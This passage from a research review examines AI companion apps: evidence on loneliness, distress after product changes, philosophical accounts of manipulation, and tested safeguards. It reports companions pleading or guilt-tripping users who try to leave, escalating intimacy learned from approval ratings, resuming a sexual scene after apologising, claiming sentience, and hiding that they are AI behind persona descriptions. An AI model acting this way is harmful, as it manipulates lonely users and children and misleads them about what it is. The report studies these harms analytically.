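Concern about people with an anxious attachment style, who worry about rejection and seek a lot of reassurance, rests more on theory than on measured outcomes. A companion that always reassures them might calm them, or it might lead them to keep seeking reassurance. If De Freitas is right about the danger of inconsistent support, an anxiously attached user might do well with a stable companion and badly with one whose personality changes every few months. A useful trial would measure people's attachment style before they start using a companion, then check after several months whether they need more or less reassurance from friends and partners.

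#### Adolescents

The trials described above offer little direct evidence about minors, since their youngest participants were university students. In the 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, according to De Freitas. About 31% found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. Some uses could be helpful, such as practising social interactions (18%) and seeking emotional or mental health support (12%).

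These figures can't show whether the teenagers ended up better or worse off. A shy 14-year-old who rehearses an invitation with a chatbot might then ask the person at school, or might never ask. Results from adults can't settle which is more common, because most adults have had years of practice at handling disagreement and rejection, while adolescents are still learning. Any harm from missing that practice might also take years to appear.

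### When a companion changes or disappears

The clearest evidence of harm comes from companies altering companions that people already love. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject." Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

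In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They argue that users felt the companion had lost its identity, even though its name and face were unchanged. In the version published in 2026, which De Freitas summarises, they also examined OpenAI's switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The switch also caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and were more likely to describe losing the companion altogether. In both communities, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health.

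Anger at a company can be hard to tell apart from grief, so the researchers also asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing their companion, but they expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet.

These were predictions from committed users, and people often misjudge how they will feel. Reddit also attracts people with complaints. But users didn't choose when the update happened, so their distress is unlikely to have caused it. That makes the event better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between heavy and light users.

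Changes to AI products other than Replika have also disrupted people's relationships with them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 disruptive changes between February 2023 and May 2026, including the closure of the companion app Soulmate, the withdrawal of GPT-4o and a 14-day limit on visible chat history in Chai. For 19 of these changes, the researchers analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from related Reddit communities, covering the period from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to detect expressions of distress and compared the trends with those in communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

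After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If one post in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.11 in 100 would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Stress declined again over the following days.

For communities starting from the same level, the odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher right after a change that removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or a form of intimacy, than after one that did not. The odds of a post expressing loneliness were about 49% higher when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version for a while, than when it did. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases.

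Do and colleagues measured language in communities, not anyone's health. A post expressing worry about other users' safety could have counted as suicidal expression. They also included most events only if users had visibly objected, so quieter changes are missing. Oddly, expressions of grief became more positive after the most disruptive changes. People may have been sharing fond memories, but this result is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the software's classifications.

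Half of the 30 disruptions had a safety or legal reason. After a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and then ended their open-ended chats in late 2025. Do and colleagues cite research in which some users found the loss highly distressing. A company or regulator should therefore count the harm of ending existing relationships separately from the harm of allowing new ones. The distress doesn't show that the ban was wrong, because continued access might have harmed more young people.

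### Why relief and loneliness can go together

The short experiments and the year-long surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after a conversation, while Folk and Dunn asked how isolated they had felt over four months. If a companion made someone feel better every night but the effect wore off by morning, it would show a benefit in the first study and might show none in the second, though the nightly relief could still be worth having.

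Selection can also make a helpful product look harmful. Suppose 500 people start with a loneliness score of 60 and another 500 with a score of 30. 40% of the lonelier group and 10% of the other group start using a companion, which lowers each user's score by 5 points. The 250 users then average 49 and the 750 non-users average 42. In a survey, users would score 7 points lonelier than non-users, even though the companion had made every user less lonely.

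Following the same people over time reduces this problem, because researchers can account for how lonely they were at the start. It doesn't rule out reverse causation, because someone whose marriage gets worse between two surveys may turn to a companion AI as they grow lonelier. Folk and Dunn's check on break-ups helps account for one such event, but people can become isolated without any event that a survey would ask about.

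Selection can hide harm as well. Heavy users were less likely to return for the second Character.AI survey, and people who delete an app after a bad experience are missing from later reviews. Most experiments also recruit people who weren't looking for a companion. They may have less to gain than lonely people who seek one out, but also less reason to keep using it until it takes up much of their time.

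Companions provide modest short-term relief. The evidence for long-term harm is weaker and suggests a small average effect. Relief could most plausibly lead to harm through displacement, when time with the companion replaces time with other people. The abstention trial shows that displacement can happen even with a chatbot that people use mainly for work, and the classmate trial shows what they might be missing. Talking to a companion after friends have gone to bed displaces little human contact, but a user who stops answering those friends' messages because the companion is easier may feel just as comforted each night and be lonelier by the following year.

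## When does deepening a bond become manipulation?

Manipulation can benefit the person being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. The tactic helps her and may be justified, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. Philosophers therefore consider how an influence works as well as its effects. They mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but they disagree about what it is.

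### Hidden, insincere and careless influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Suppose an app worked out that a user felt loneliest at 11 p.m. on Sundays and sent affectionate messages then. The user would see the messages but not the reason for their timing.

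Guilt trips and nagging seem manipulative even though their targets could not miss them, which is the obvious difficulty for the hidden-influence account. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. A victim who could have noticed then seems partly to blame. Defenders of the account can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other reason, and that if they give in, they have acted on a bad reason but made the decision themselves.

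In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting, whether or not the attempt is hidden. In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he would like to eat, and he sulks to make his preference count for more than it should.

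For Noggle, the ideal setting is whatever the influencer believes it to be, just as a lie is something the speaker believes to be false. A designer who sincerely thought users ought to adore a character would therefore not be manipulating them, even if things turned out badly. Noggle accepts this consequence but points out that sincere people can do wrong in other ways.

Klenk thinks manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator picks a method to make someone do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons to do so. By this definition, a companion app's notifications are manipulative if the company only wanted more visits and would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to open the app. Klenk acknowledges that a lot of ordinary selling then counts as manipulation, and doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong.

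The dark-pattern standard from Rauh and colleagues' audit depends only on who gains and who loses, not on anyone's state of mind. Outsiders can therefore apply it without reading a company's emails, but they need evidence that the user is worse off, which is hard to find for a locked level. Secret influence that left the user no worse off would not meet this standard, though it would count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account.

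### Five questions to ask about a companion

The philosopher Anne Barnhill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests a practical way round the disagreement. People can identify the feature of an influence that made someone call it manipulative, then ask whether that feature is a problem. The accounts above, together with theories of manipulation as pressure, point to five questions:

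- Is the mechanism visible to the user?
- Does it use a known vulnerability, such as loneliness or the urge to comfort someone who is upset?
- Whose interest does it serve?
- What does it cost the user to refuse or leave? In a standard example of manipulation as pressure, a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise.
- Would the user endorse the influence on reflection? Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking.

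None of these questions is about the designer's intent. Intention matters a great deal in Noggle's account, but he concedes that people can seldom be sure whether a stranger is acting manipulatively. The table applies the questions to five cases.

| Case | Visible? | Vulnerability | Whose interest? | Cost of refusing or leaving | Endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult plays a dating game with an open affection meter | Yes | Mild: the wish to finish | Mainly the player's | Lost progress | Probably |
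| The same meter, with paid shortcuts | The price is, but perhaps not the reason for the wait | Impatience, and fondness for the character | Shared, but more the company's as the wait grows | A longer wait | Depends on the bill |
| A hidden instruction makes the character codependent | No | The urge to comfort | Mainly the company's, unless the user wanted such a character | Guilt | Doubtful, unless the user chose it |
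| A model escalates because training rewarded approval | No, perhaps not even to the company | Enjoyment of praise and affection | Unclear | Depends on what the model learned | Unclear |
| Any of these with a 14-year-old | Less than to an adult | Inexperience, on top of the rest | Rarely the child's | Probably higher | The child's endorsement can't settle it |

### The meter, the shortcut and the needy character

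The open meter is the easiest case to defend. Players can see the score and know roughly what raises it, so the meter hardly counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account. It also shows them how close they are to the next scene, which gives them a reason to continue if they want to see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions drama and games as cases where playing on emotions or tricking an opponent may not be wrong at all. On Klenk's account, a designer who added the meter only because it brought players back, and didn't care why, would still be manipulating them. That manipulation seems harmless if the players enjoy the game and can stop playing.

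Paid shortcuts change this because the company profits from the wait. In the invented app described earlier, a user on day 6 could pay $10 to skip eight days. Someone who understands the offer and can afford it has simply bought something. But suppose the user has already reached their own limit of $20 a month when the app displays the shortcut beside the character's unopened message. Noggle counts tempting people as manipulation because it aims to make them want something more than they think they should. Susser and colleagues' definition covers this case less easily because the user can see the offer and the price.

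A company can also use the character to make sales. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, Kaczmarek imagines a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a bot. If the company designed her displays of emotion to get him to buy the premium version, Kaczmarek thinks the product is undoubtedly deceptive. The man has misunderstood the purpose of her affection.

A hidden instruction to be codependent looks bad on every account, but how bad depends on what the user chose. Ani's posted instructions told the model to play a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship. If the app had described her that way and an adult had chosen her for it, the instruction would be no worse than an actor's script. But a user who expected a cheerful friend would see her distress without knowing that a company had instructed the model to show it.

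A useful test from Noggle's account is whether the user's emotion fits the situation. Pity for a lonely character fits the story, as it would in a film. It fits less well if the user cancels dinner with real friends because the character dreads being alone. A company that wrote the character's lines to produce that result would be doing what Hansel does when he sulks, except that Hansel really does want his choice of restaurant.

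### A model that learned to escalate

The accounts disagree most about models that escalate intimacy without anyone having told them to. Suppose users give more thumbs-ups to affectionate replies, a company trains a model on those ratings, and the model learns to propose marriage. On Noggle's 1996 account this isn't manipulation, because nobody tried to lead anyone astray. Nobody hid the influence either, although users couldn't easily discover it.

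*Rethinking Manipulation* supports the opposite answer. It argues that manipulators are indifferent to how they achieve their goal, and gives YouTube's "watch next" recommendations as an example. That system optimises for a goal without checking whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch. A companion trained purely to keep people talking would be similar. Training for approval is less clear-cut, since a thumbs-up records something the user liked. But people give it in the moment, and they may feel differently a month later about where the conversations have led.

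The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to treat AI systems that may lack intent. One can drop intent as a requirement for manipulation, keep it and deny that the system manipulates anyone, say that the system manipulates in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care. The last option seems the most useful for companion AI because it makes the company's knowledge important. Marcia Baron has argued that a person can manipulate others by aiming to get their way while being reckless about the means. A company surprised by its model's behaviour may not meet that description. It probably does if it discovers that the model pleads with lonely users, sees that the pleading raises revenue and leaves it in place.

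The dark-pattern standard applies from the start if the escalation leaves users worse off and benefits the company. It can identify a design worth changing, but it can't show that anyone deserves blame.

### The same designs with a 14-year-old

A 14-year-old can read an affection meter as well as an adult can, but may not realise that a company set the length of the wait in order to sell a way to skip it. Theories that treat manipulation as trickery imply that less sophisticated people are more exposed to it. Kaczmarek argues that how much we should blame people for deceiving themselves depends on their autonomy and their cognitive, social and emotional abilities. An adult who overspends on a character bears some responsibility, but a child bears much less.

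A visible intimacy meter in a game about befriending a dragon may still be fine for a teenager. Romance is different, and sexual escalation with a child is harmful for the same reasons grooming is, however openly the app displays the stages. Calling it manipulation adds little. Sophie Gibert, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, and this case fits her view well.

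In a US lawsuit described by Prospect, the parents of a 14-year-old boy claimed that he died because of an emotional and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. When he told the chatbot he loved it, it replied that it loved him too. Whatever caused his death, a company can't defend a design like this by saying that the boy chose the character.

### The case for letting adults choose

Adults who love their companions have a good answer to most of these worries, which is that they know they are talking to software. The heavy users Manoli and colleagues interviewed knew this too. If such a user enjoys hearing that a character missed them, it isn't clear what anyone has tricked them into believing.

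Several philosophers have developed this thought into a theory called fictionalism. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that people who talk to these systems play an elaborate game of make-believe, imagining that the AI has a life of its own, including things it does while they are away. The user's feelings are real, as a reader's tears over a novel are. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further, arguing that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within the fiction. On this view, "I love you" from a companion resembles an actor's line, and increasing the intimacy in stages is just a way of pacing the story well.

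Human courtship escalates too, and not always by rational argument. People dress up for a first date, hide their worst habits for a while and time their compliments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that cultivating romantic love often involves, and may even require, a good deal of manipulation. She also argues that manipulation leaves people free to choose, and that a self-governing person wouldn't necessarily object to it. If adults may court each other this way, it seems odd to forbid them to buy a simulation of courtship, particularly when it comforts them.

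It is also unattractive to tell other people that their happiness doesn't count. Kaczmarek suggests that someone may be right to tell themselves, "I shouldn't settle for simulation", without being entitled to tell a lonely person the same thing. The word "manipulation" makes such interference easier, because it implies that the user's choice wasn't really theirs. The encyclopedia notes the paradox that critics can use a theory meant to protect people's choices to dismiss those choices, especially when those people aren't part of an elite. Companion users already face ridicule, so they have reason to worry about this.

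This defence succeeds for the open meter, because an adult who understands the game, likes it and can leave needs no further justification for playing. It works less well for the other designs, and fictionalism alone is not enough to defend them. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the theory is illuminating but argues that it leaves the ethical concerns unresolved.

### Knowing how it works may not help

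People can recognise an influence and still give in to it. Noggle makes this point about temptation and about playing on someone's emotions. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows exactly how and why advertisers target her, but she still begins to have doubts.

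Companion users report something similar. According to PRISM's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship*, many people who mourned the loss of GPT-4o fully understood that it wasn't conscious, and their grief was no less real. The curiosity hint that delayed users' goodbyes in De Freitas's experiments is weaker evidence, because the people who rated it as manipulative were not the ones who stayed.

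Grief for a fictional character is not evidence of wrongdoing, and a fictionalist could point out that crying over a novel doesn't mean the novelist manipulated anyone. But a companion character, unlike one in a novel, can ask for $10 or object when the user leaves. When the character's unhappiness leads to a real payment or a cancelled dinner, the consequences are no longer confined to the story. Neuroscience News, reporting a later paper by Tom Roberts, raises a related worry that a user may treat a chatbot as a fictional character and still become less critical of what this charming friend tells them about politics or the news.

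The comparison with courtship also has limits. Noggle argues that genuine friendship depends on both people implicitly agreeing not to manipulate each other. According to the encyclopedia, Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a particular relationship. This suggests judging a companion by what its maker offers. A company that sells a romantic game can use suspense and rivalry because players expect them. A company that sells a caring friend has invited users to trust the companion, so it can't excuse guilt-tripping them as part of a game.

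### Agreeing to the first stage

Users who consent to a relationship with an AI usually consent only to how it begins. Suppose a user agrees to friendly chat on the first day. By day 14 the character is their girlfriend and has started to complain when they go out. The user would have refused this on the first day, but accepts it now because they don't want to lose her. Their acceptance is genuine, but it depends on an attachment that the earlier stages helped create. Medical ethicists commonly hold that manipulated consent isn't valid. By that standard, if the earlier stages were manipulative, the user's later consent isn't valid.

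If they weren't, it is harder to say what has gone wrong. Human love also changes what people will accept, and nobody can agree in advance to everything a marriage will involve. A user might look back on day 14 and be glad they changed. If we dismiss that judgement because the character influenced it, we would also have to dismiss people's judgements about most human relationships.

A more modest requirement is that agreement to one stage shouldn't count as agreement to the next. The user should know roughly what is coming, or be able to turn it down when it arrives and keep what they already have. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a companion cited the stage of the relationship to overrule a woman's objection. It treated her earlier agreement as binding, which would be unacceptable from a human partner.

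What users would endorse on reflection also depends on when they are asked. Someone deep in a relationship may endorse everything about it, then endorse nothing a month after a painful update. A judgement made during a calm week away from the app is probably better than either, but it should still be the user's own. If a man decides after such a week that he likes having a jealous AI girlfriend, his friends may find it sad, but their disagreement alone doesn't show that he was manipulated.

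### Is "I love you" a deception?

Knox and colleagues define deception as being led to believe something false by another's wilful misrepresentation. By this definition, a model that declares its love doesn't deceive a user who is certain it feels nothing, because the user acquires no false belief. Kaczmarek would call a well-meaning companion deceptive only in a weak sense that also covers any virtual assistant that sounds sympathetic. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) is stricter because it classifies systems by what they claim. A chatbot that claims to be humanlike, to have agency and to have a self is at Level 3, while one that corrects the user and is open about the illusion can be at Level 1. A companion that professes love could therefore be at Level 3 even if its user doesn't believe it.

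However, a user can know that a companion is software and still believe that it has feelings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the logs of 19 people, all of whom misjudged the chatbot's sentience. One wrote that it was as self-aware as they were "as a human", so they knew it wasn't human. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, it was 7.4 times more likely to express such interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Users in a study of delusional spirals are not typical, but their logs show that a chatbot can undermine the knowledge the fictionalist defence relies on when a user most wants to believe that the chatbot has feelings.

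It matters, then, whether the user is still playing, like the woman who enjoyed her companion's made-up restaurant visit. If she had asked in earnest whether he existed, a confident "yes" would have been a factual claim that nobody could support. The company couldn't excuse that answer as fiction, because she would have been asking where the fiction ended.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, includes a difficult case in which a teenager asks a chatbot to say "I love you" once, without the explanation, because it would make the night less bad. The teenager says they know the chatbot can't mean it. The chatbot refuses to present love as its own feeling and tells them that they deserve love. If the teenager's understanding is as firm as it sounds, saying the words wouldn't deceive them, and refusing an adult in the same position would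 seem fussy. The refusal is easier to defend with a distressed adolescent, who had also asked the chatbot to say something comforting again and "not call it pretend this time".

A declaration of feeling can also manipulate without deceiving. "I'll be all alone if you go" can keep someone from leaving even if they don't believe it, because they may feel the urge to comfort anyway. An adult who has chosen a romantic character has good reason to expect "I love you", and can enjoy it and log off. A plea made just as they try to leave is harder to justify, even if they know that nobody will be alone.

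## Which design safeguards help?

Researchers have proposed many safeguards for companion AI but have tested very few on its users. In the table, "tested" means that a controlled experiment compared people with and without the safeguard, whatever the result. "Indirectly supported" means that related evidence gives some reason to expect a benefit.

| Safeguard | What it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
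| No affection or sexual content locked behind levels | Having to earn intimacy | Untested |
| No points for confiding and no streaks | Returning for the reward | Untested |
| User control over the pace and type of relationship | Escalation the user didn't choose | Untested |
| Neutral goodbye | Pressure to stay | Tested: people left sooner |
| Limits on claimed need or jealousy | The urge to comfort | Indirectly supported |
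| Less relationship-seeking model | Wanting the companion more while liking it less | Tested: small benefit over four weeks |
| Break reminders | Long sessions | Untested |
| Reminders that the companion isn't human | Attachment and false beliefs | Untested and disputed |
| Limited memory | The sense of being known | Tested: little effect over four weeks |
| Age checks | Children's exposure to romance and sex | Untested |
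| Notice and support when a service changes | Grief and distress | Notice tested once; support indirectly supported |

### Levels, streaks and the user's own pace

The car wash and café experiments suggest that people would open an app less often if it showed no target to reach, but that wouldn't necessarily make them less dependent on it. Removing points for confiding might have even less effect, since participants in Hwang and colleagues' experiment confided more over time without earning points.

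Streaks are probably the easiest feature to remove, because they add nothing to the character or the story and mainly penalise users for missing a day. Levels are harder to judge, since an adult may enjoy a romance that unfolds slowly. A company could keep the slow story for people who like it and let everyone else open any chapter from the start.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recommends that companions match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. This would protect someone who wants a friend but do little for someone who is falling in love, because the model would answer each declaration of love with one of its own. A setting such as "friends only", chosen in a calm moment, might work better if the model keeps to it. One woman in the study told her companion to stop sexualising a dinner scene, and it apologised but then started again.

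*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, recommends letting users set boundaries, delete memories and reset the relationship's continuity. However, teenagers might not use these controls when they most need them.

### Goodbyes, neediness and warmth

The neutral goodbye is the safeguard with the clearest evidence. People in De Freitas's experiment left much sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a hint of something more to come. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference, so users would probably lose little if companies dropped the hints. But companies can't be expected to drop them just to keep customers happy. De Freitas told Karpas that people might abandon an app if they detect manipulation, which makes the tactics they don't notice the most worrying.

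The same research found that pleas and guilt at goodbye made people more inclined to quit, which gives companies a reason to drop them. There is less evidence about neediness earlier in a conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* would rule out jealousy, neediness and distress whenever a teenager disengages. Adults could still choose a jealous character, as long as it stops protesting when they really want to leave.

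Companies could also make the model itself less relationship-seeking. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, slightly fewer people showed the dependency profile with a cold AI than with a warm one, though the cold versions were less engaging. The participants hadn't gone looking for a companion, whereas someone who wants an AI girlfriend may install another app if they get a formal assistant. A modest reduction in warmth therefore seems more practical than a cold companion.

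### Break reminders and friction

OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. No published trial appears to have tested whether such reminders reduce emotional dependence.

The closest evidence is the trial in which Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI for either one day or two weeks. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly more, and the difference in daily social contact between the groups grew over the two weeks. If people need that long to change their habits, a ten-minute pause may achieve very little. Two weeks after the trial, the longer-break group said they were still using AI less, but their ChatGPT records showed no statistically significant difference. Participants were also paid to stop, whereas a user can dismiss a reminder with one tap.

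Designers can also add friction, small obstacles that make people stop and think. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) explores six designs, but they are meant to reduce unthinking reliance on AI for tasks. The researchers rejected shaking text and random capital letters because these only made replies hard to read. Designers of companion apps would need similar care, because a prompt to take a break might help someone making small talk at 2 a.m. but hurt someone describing a parent's death.

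### Reminding users that the companion isn't human

Some US states require chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human, on the theory that people who remember this will become less attached. For emotionally sensitive conversations, an opinion piece in Undark (2025) similarly calls for frequent reminders that the user is talking to an AI with clear limits, rather than a single notice at the start.

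Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, challenged this approach in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that users already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. They also think reminders could do harm in two ways:

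- People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this may encourage them to confide more and grow more attached.
- Someone who already feels isolated may feel even more alone when told that their one source of support isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

WUWM (2026) reports a related concern that people may confide in a chatbot without the confidentiality they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

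The claim that users already know they are talking to a chatbot is well supported. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment in which 98% of participants who saw no AI label still knew this. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that her research also finds very few users who are unaware of it.

It is less clear that reminders would make people more attached. If users already know the companion is a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it, though it might bring an existing one to mind. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI label reduced closeness, which suggests the opposite effect. But that study compared people with different beliefs rather than reminding them of something they already knew.

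The risk to isolated people is still a hypothesis, but it is plausible and serious enough to test before companies send reminders to millions of them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject reminders altogether. They want to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also call for research on the wording. They disagree most with the Undark piece about emotional conversations, where the piece recommends frequent reminders and they think reminders could do the most damage.

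The wording of a notice matters because some users know that a companion is software but believe it has feelings, and "You are talking to an AI" doesn't correct that belief. A notice could instead explain what the product is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. A companion app might tell users that the company earns more when they keep chatting, although disclosure that reduces persuasion may not reduce attachment.

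A less intrusive option is to make sure a companion answers truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is an AI. Models don't do this reliably. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that longer persona descriptions made models less likely to reveal that they were AI when asked, even if the description contained no instructions about such questions. Companion characters often have long descriptions, so developers should test how each character answers.

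### Should a companion forget?

A companion that remembers yesterday's argument or a favourite song can seem to know the user. The case for limiting memory is that this continuity strengthens the bond and gives the user more to lose by leaving. A European proposal to restrict memory for minors also responds to the worry that persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

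Roeingh also explains the main objection, which is that if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and the companion has no record of it the next day, it may miss the significance of an ambiguous message. The European proposal therefore makes an exception for safety, but the company would then keep a record of the child's most distressing conversations while deleting the harmless ones.

The evidence that a companion AI's forgetting would weaken attachment is poor. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had little effect on most outcomes. The trial lasted a month, which may be too short to show the effects of a year of shared history, but the result is a reason not to expect much from memory limits alone. The experiment with a chatbot posing as a stranger suggests that forgetting could even encourage some people to confide.

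Users may also value their chat history. Do and colleagues report that when Chai limited visible chats to the last 14 days, people objected because they liked to revisit and resume old conversations. For adults, control over memory seems better than a fixed limit. A user could delete the record of an unhappy month and keep the rest. For children, a company could store a brief safety note separately and prevent the character from using it in affectionate remarks such as "I've been thinking about what you told me."

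### What companies have changed

Character.AI has made the largest change for minors. It first gave teenagers a version that restricted romantic and mature content, then limited their chat time, then ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late November 2025. Meta has also restricted minors' use of its AI. These measures depend on knowing who is a minor. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation software with outside checks, but the Grok app still accepted any birth date when Common Sense Media tested it that winter.

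An effective age check would keep children away from sexual role-play. It is less clear whether a complete ban on open-ended chat would leave teenagers better off. Some may see more of their friends, while others may move to an app with fewer protections. To find out, researchers would need to follow the teenagers who lost access, including those who switched apps.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. It said it would add such tests to its standard safety checks for new models.

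OpenAI made all these measurements itself, using its own definition of good behaviour and an automated grader. They show that OpenAI can change how a model replies, but they don't show whether users became less dependent. OpenAI also began routing some sensitive conversations to different models. Do and colleagues note that some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and moved them away from the model they preferred.

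Safety measures can therefore cause disruptions that distress attached users, and companies often handle such changes badly. In 20 of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues studied, users received no adequate information beforehand. Soulmate gave about a week's notice before closing. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, released software to keep its basic functions working.

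Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a warning before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached people. The benefit of notice is less clear in their own Reddit data. Poor communication was not associated with a larger immediate rise in distress, but it was associated with a larger increase in expressions of depression over the following days. Practical help was more consistently associated with milder reactions. Warnings and practical help cost little compared with running a companion service, so companies have little excuse for omitting them.

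*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) goes further and proposes that a companion should prepare users for human relationships, for example by encouraging them to reconnect with people they know. This suits someone who has drifted away from friends. It could feel like a rejection to someone who chose a companion because human company seemed out of reach, and an adult who is content with the relationship may not want to be prepared for any other.

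### Testing for escalation before release

Most safety tests grade a model's reply to a single message. Such a test would have missed the problem in the dinner scene, because the companion's apology was a good answer and the problem came afterwards. Suppose a companion apologises after 95% of refusals, but returns to the unwanted subject within a week in 30% of those cases. It would score 95% on a test of single replies, but the user's refusal would hold only about two-thirds of the time (0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%).

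Other behaviours also take time to appear. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for 14 human-like behaviours in five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of instances first appeared after the opening turn. A human-like reply also made further human-like behaviour more likely in the next reply.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 800 longer conversations of up to 12 turns each. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, played four adult users, including a student who wanted help with homework and a recently widowed retiree. The simulated user began with an ordinary request, then grew steadily more attached, grew more dependent, increasingly treated the model as human, or did all three. In a control condition, it did none of these. Two judge models scored every reply from 0 (maintaining boundaries)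 to 3 (actively reinforcing the bond).

When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models reinforced the bond significantly more than in the control condition. The exceptions were two Claude models. GPT-5 had the smallest increase of the six, at 0.24 points, and Gemini 3 Flash had the largest, at 0.85. A Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Models from the same company tended to behave alike whatever their size, so Singh and colleagues think companies' training choices affect this behaviour and could change it.

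Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, which could favour other Claude models. The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order but saw much smaller differences between them. The judges disagreed sharply about the control conversations, in which the user isn't escalating, giving them average scores of 0.29 and 1.21. This is a problem for measuring unprompted escalation, which would show up in those conversations.

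Longer tests also need realistic users. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulated users are too cooperative and volunteer personal details that real people would hold back. The researchers trained a simulator that moves through five levels of trust. The simulated user reveals feelings only after the companion has listened well, saves its deepest vulnerabilities for later, and retreats one level if the companion judges or lectures it. When the researchers replaced this simulator with an ordinary model told to play the user, the ranking of companions barely changed but all their scores rose, so a company using the easier test could overestimate how good its product is.

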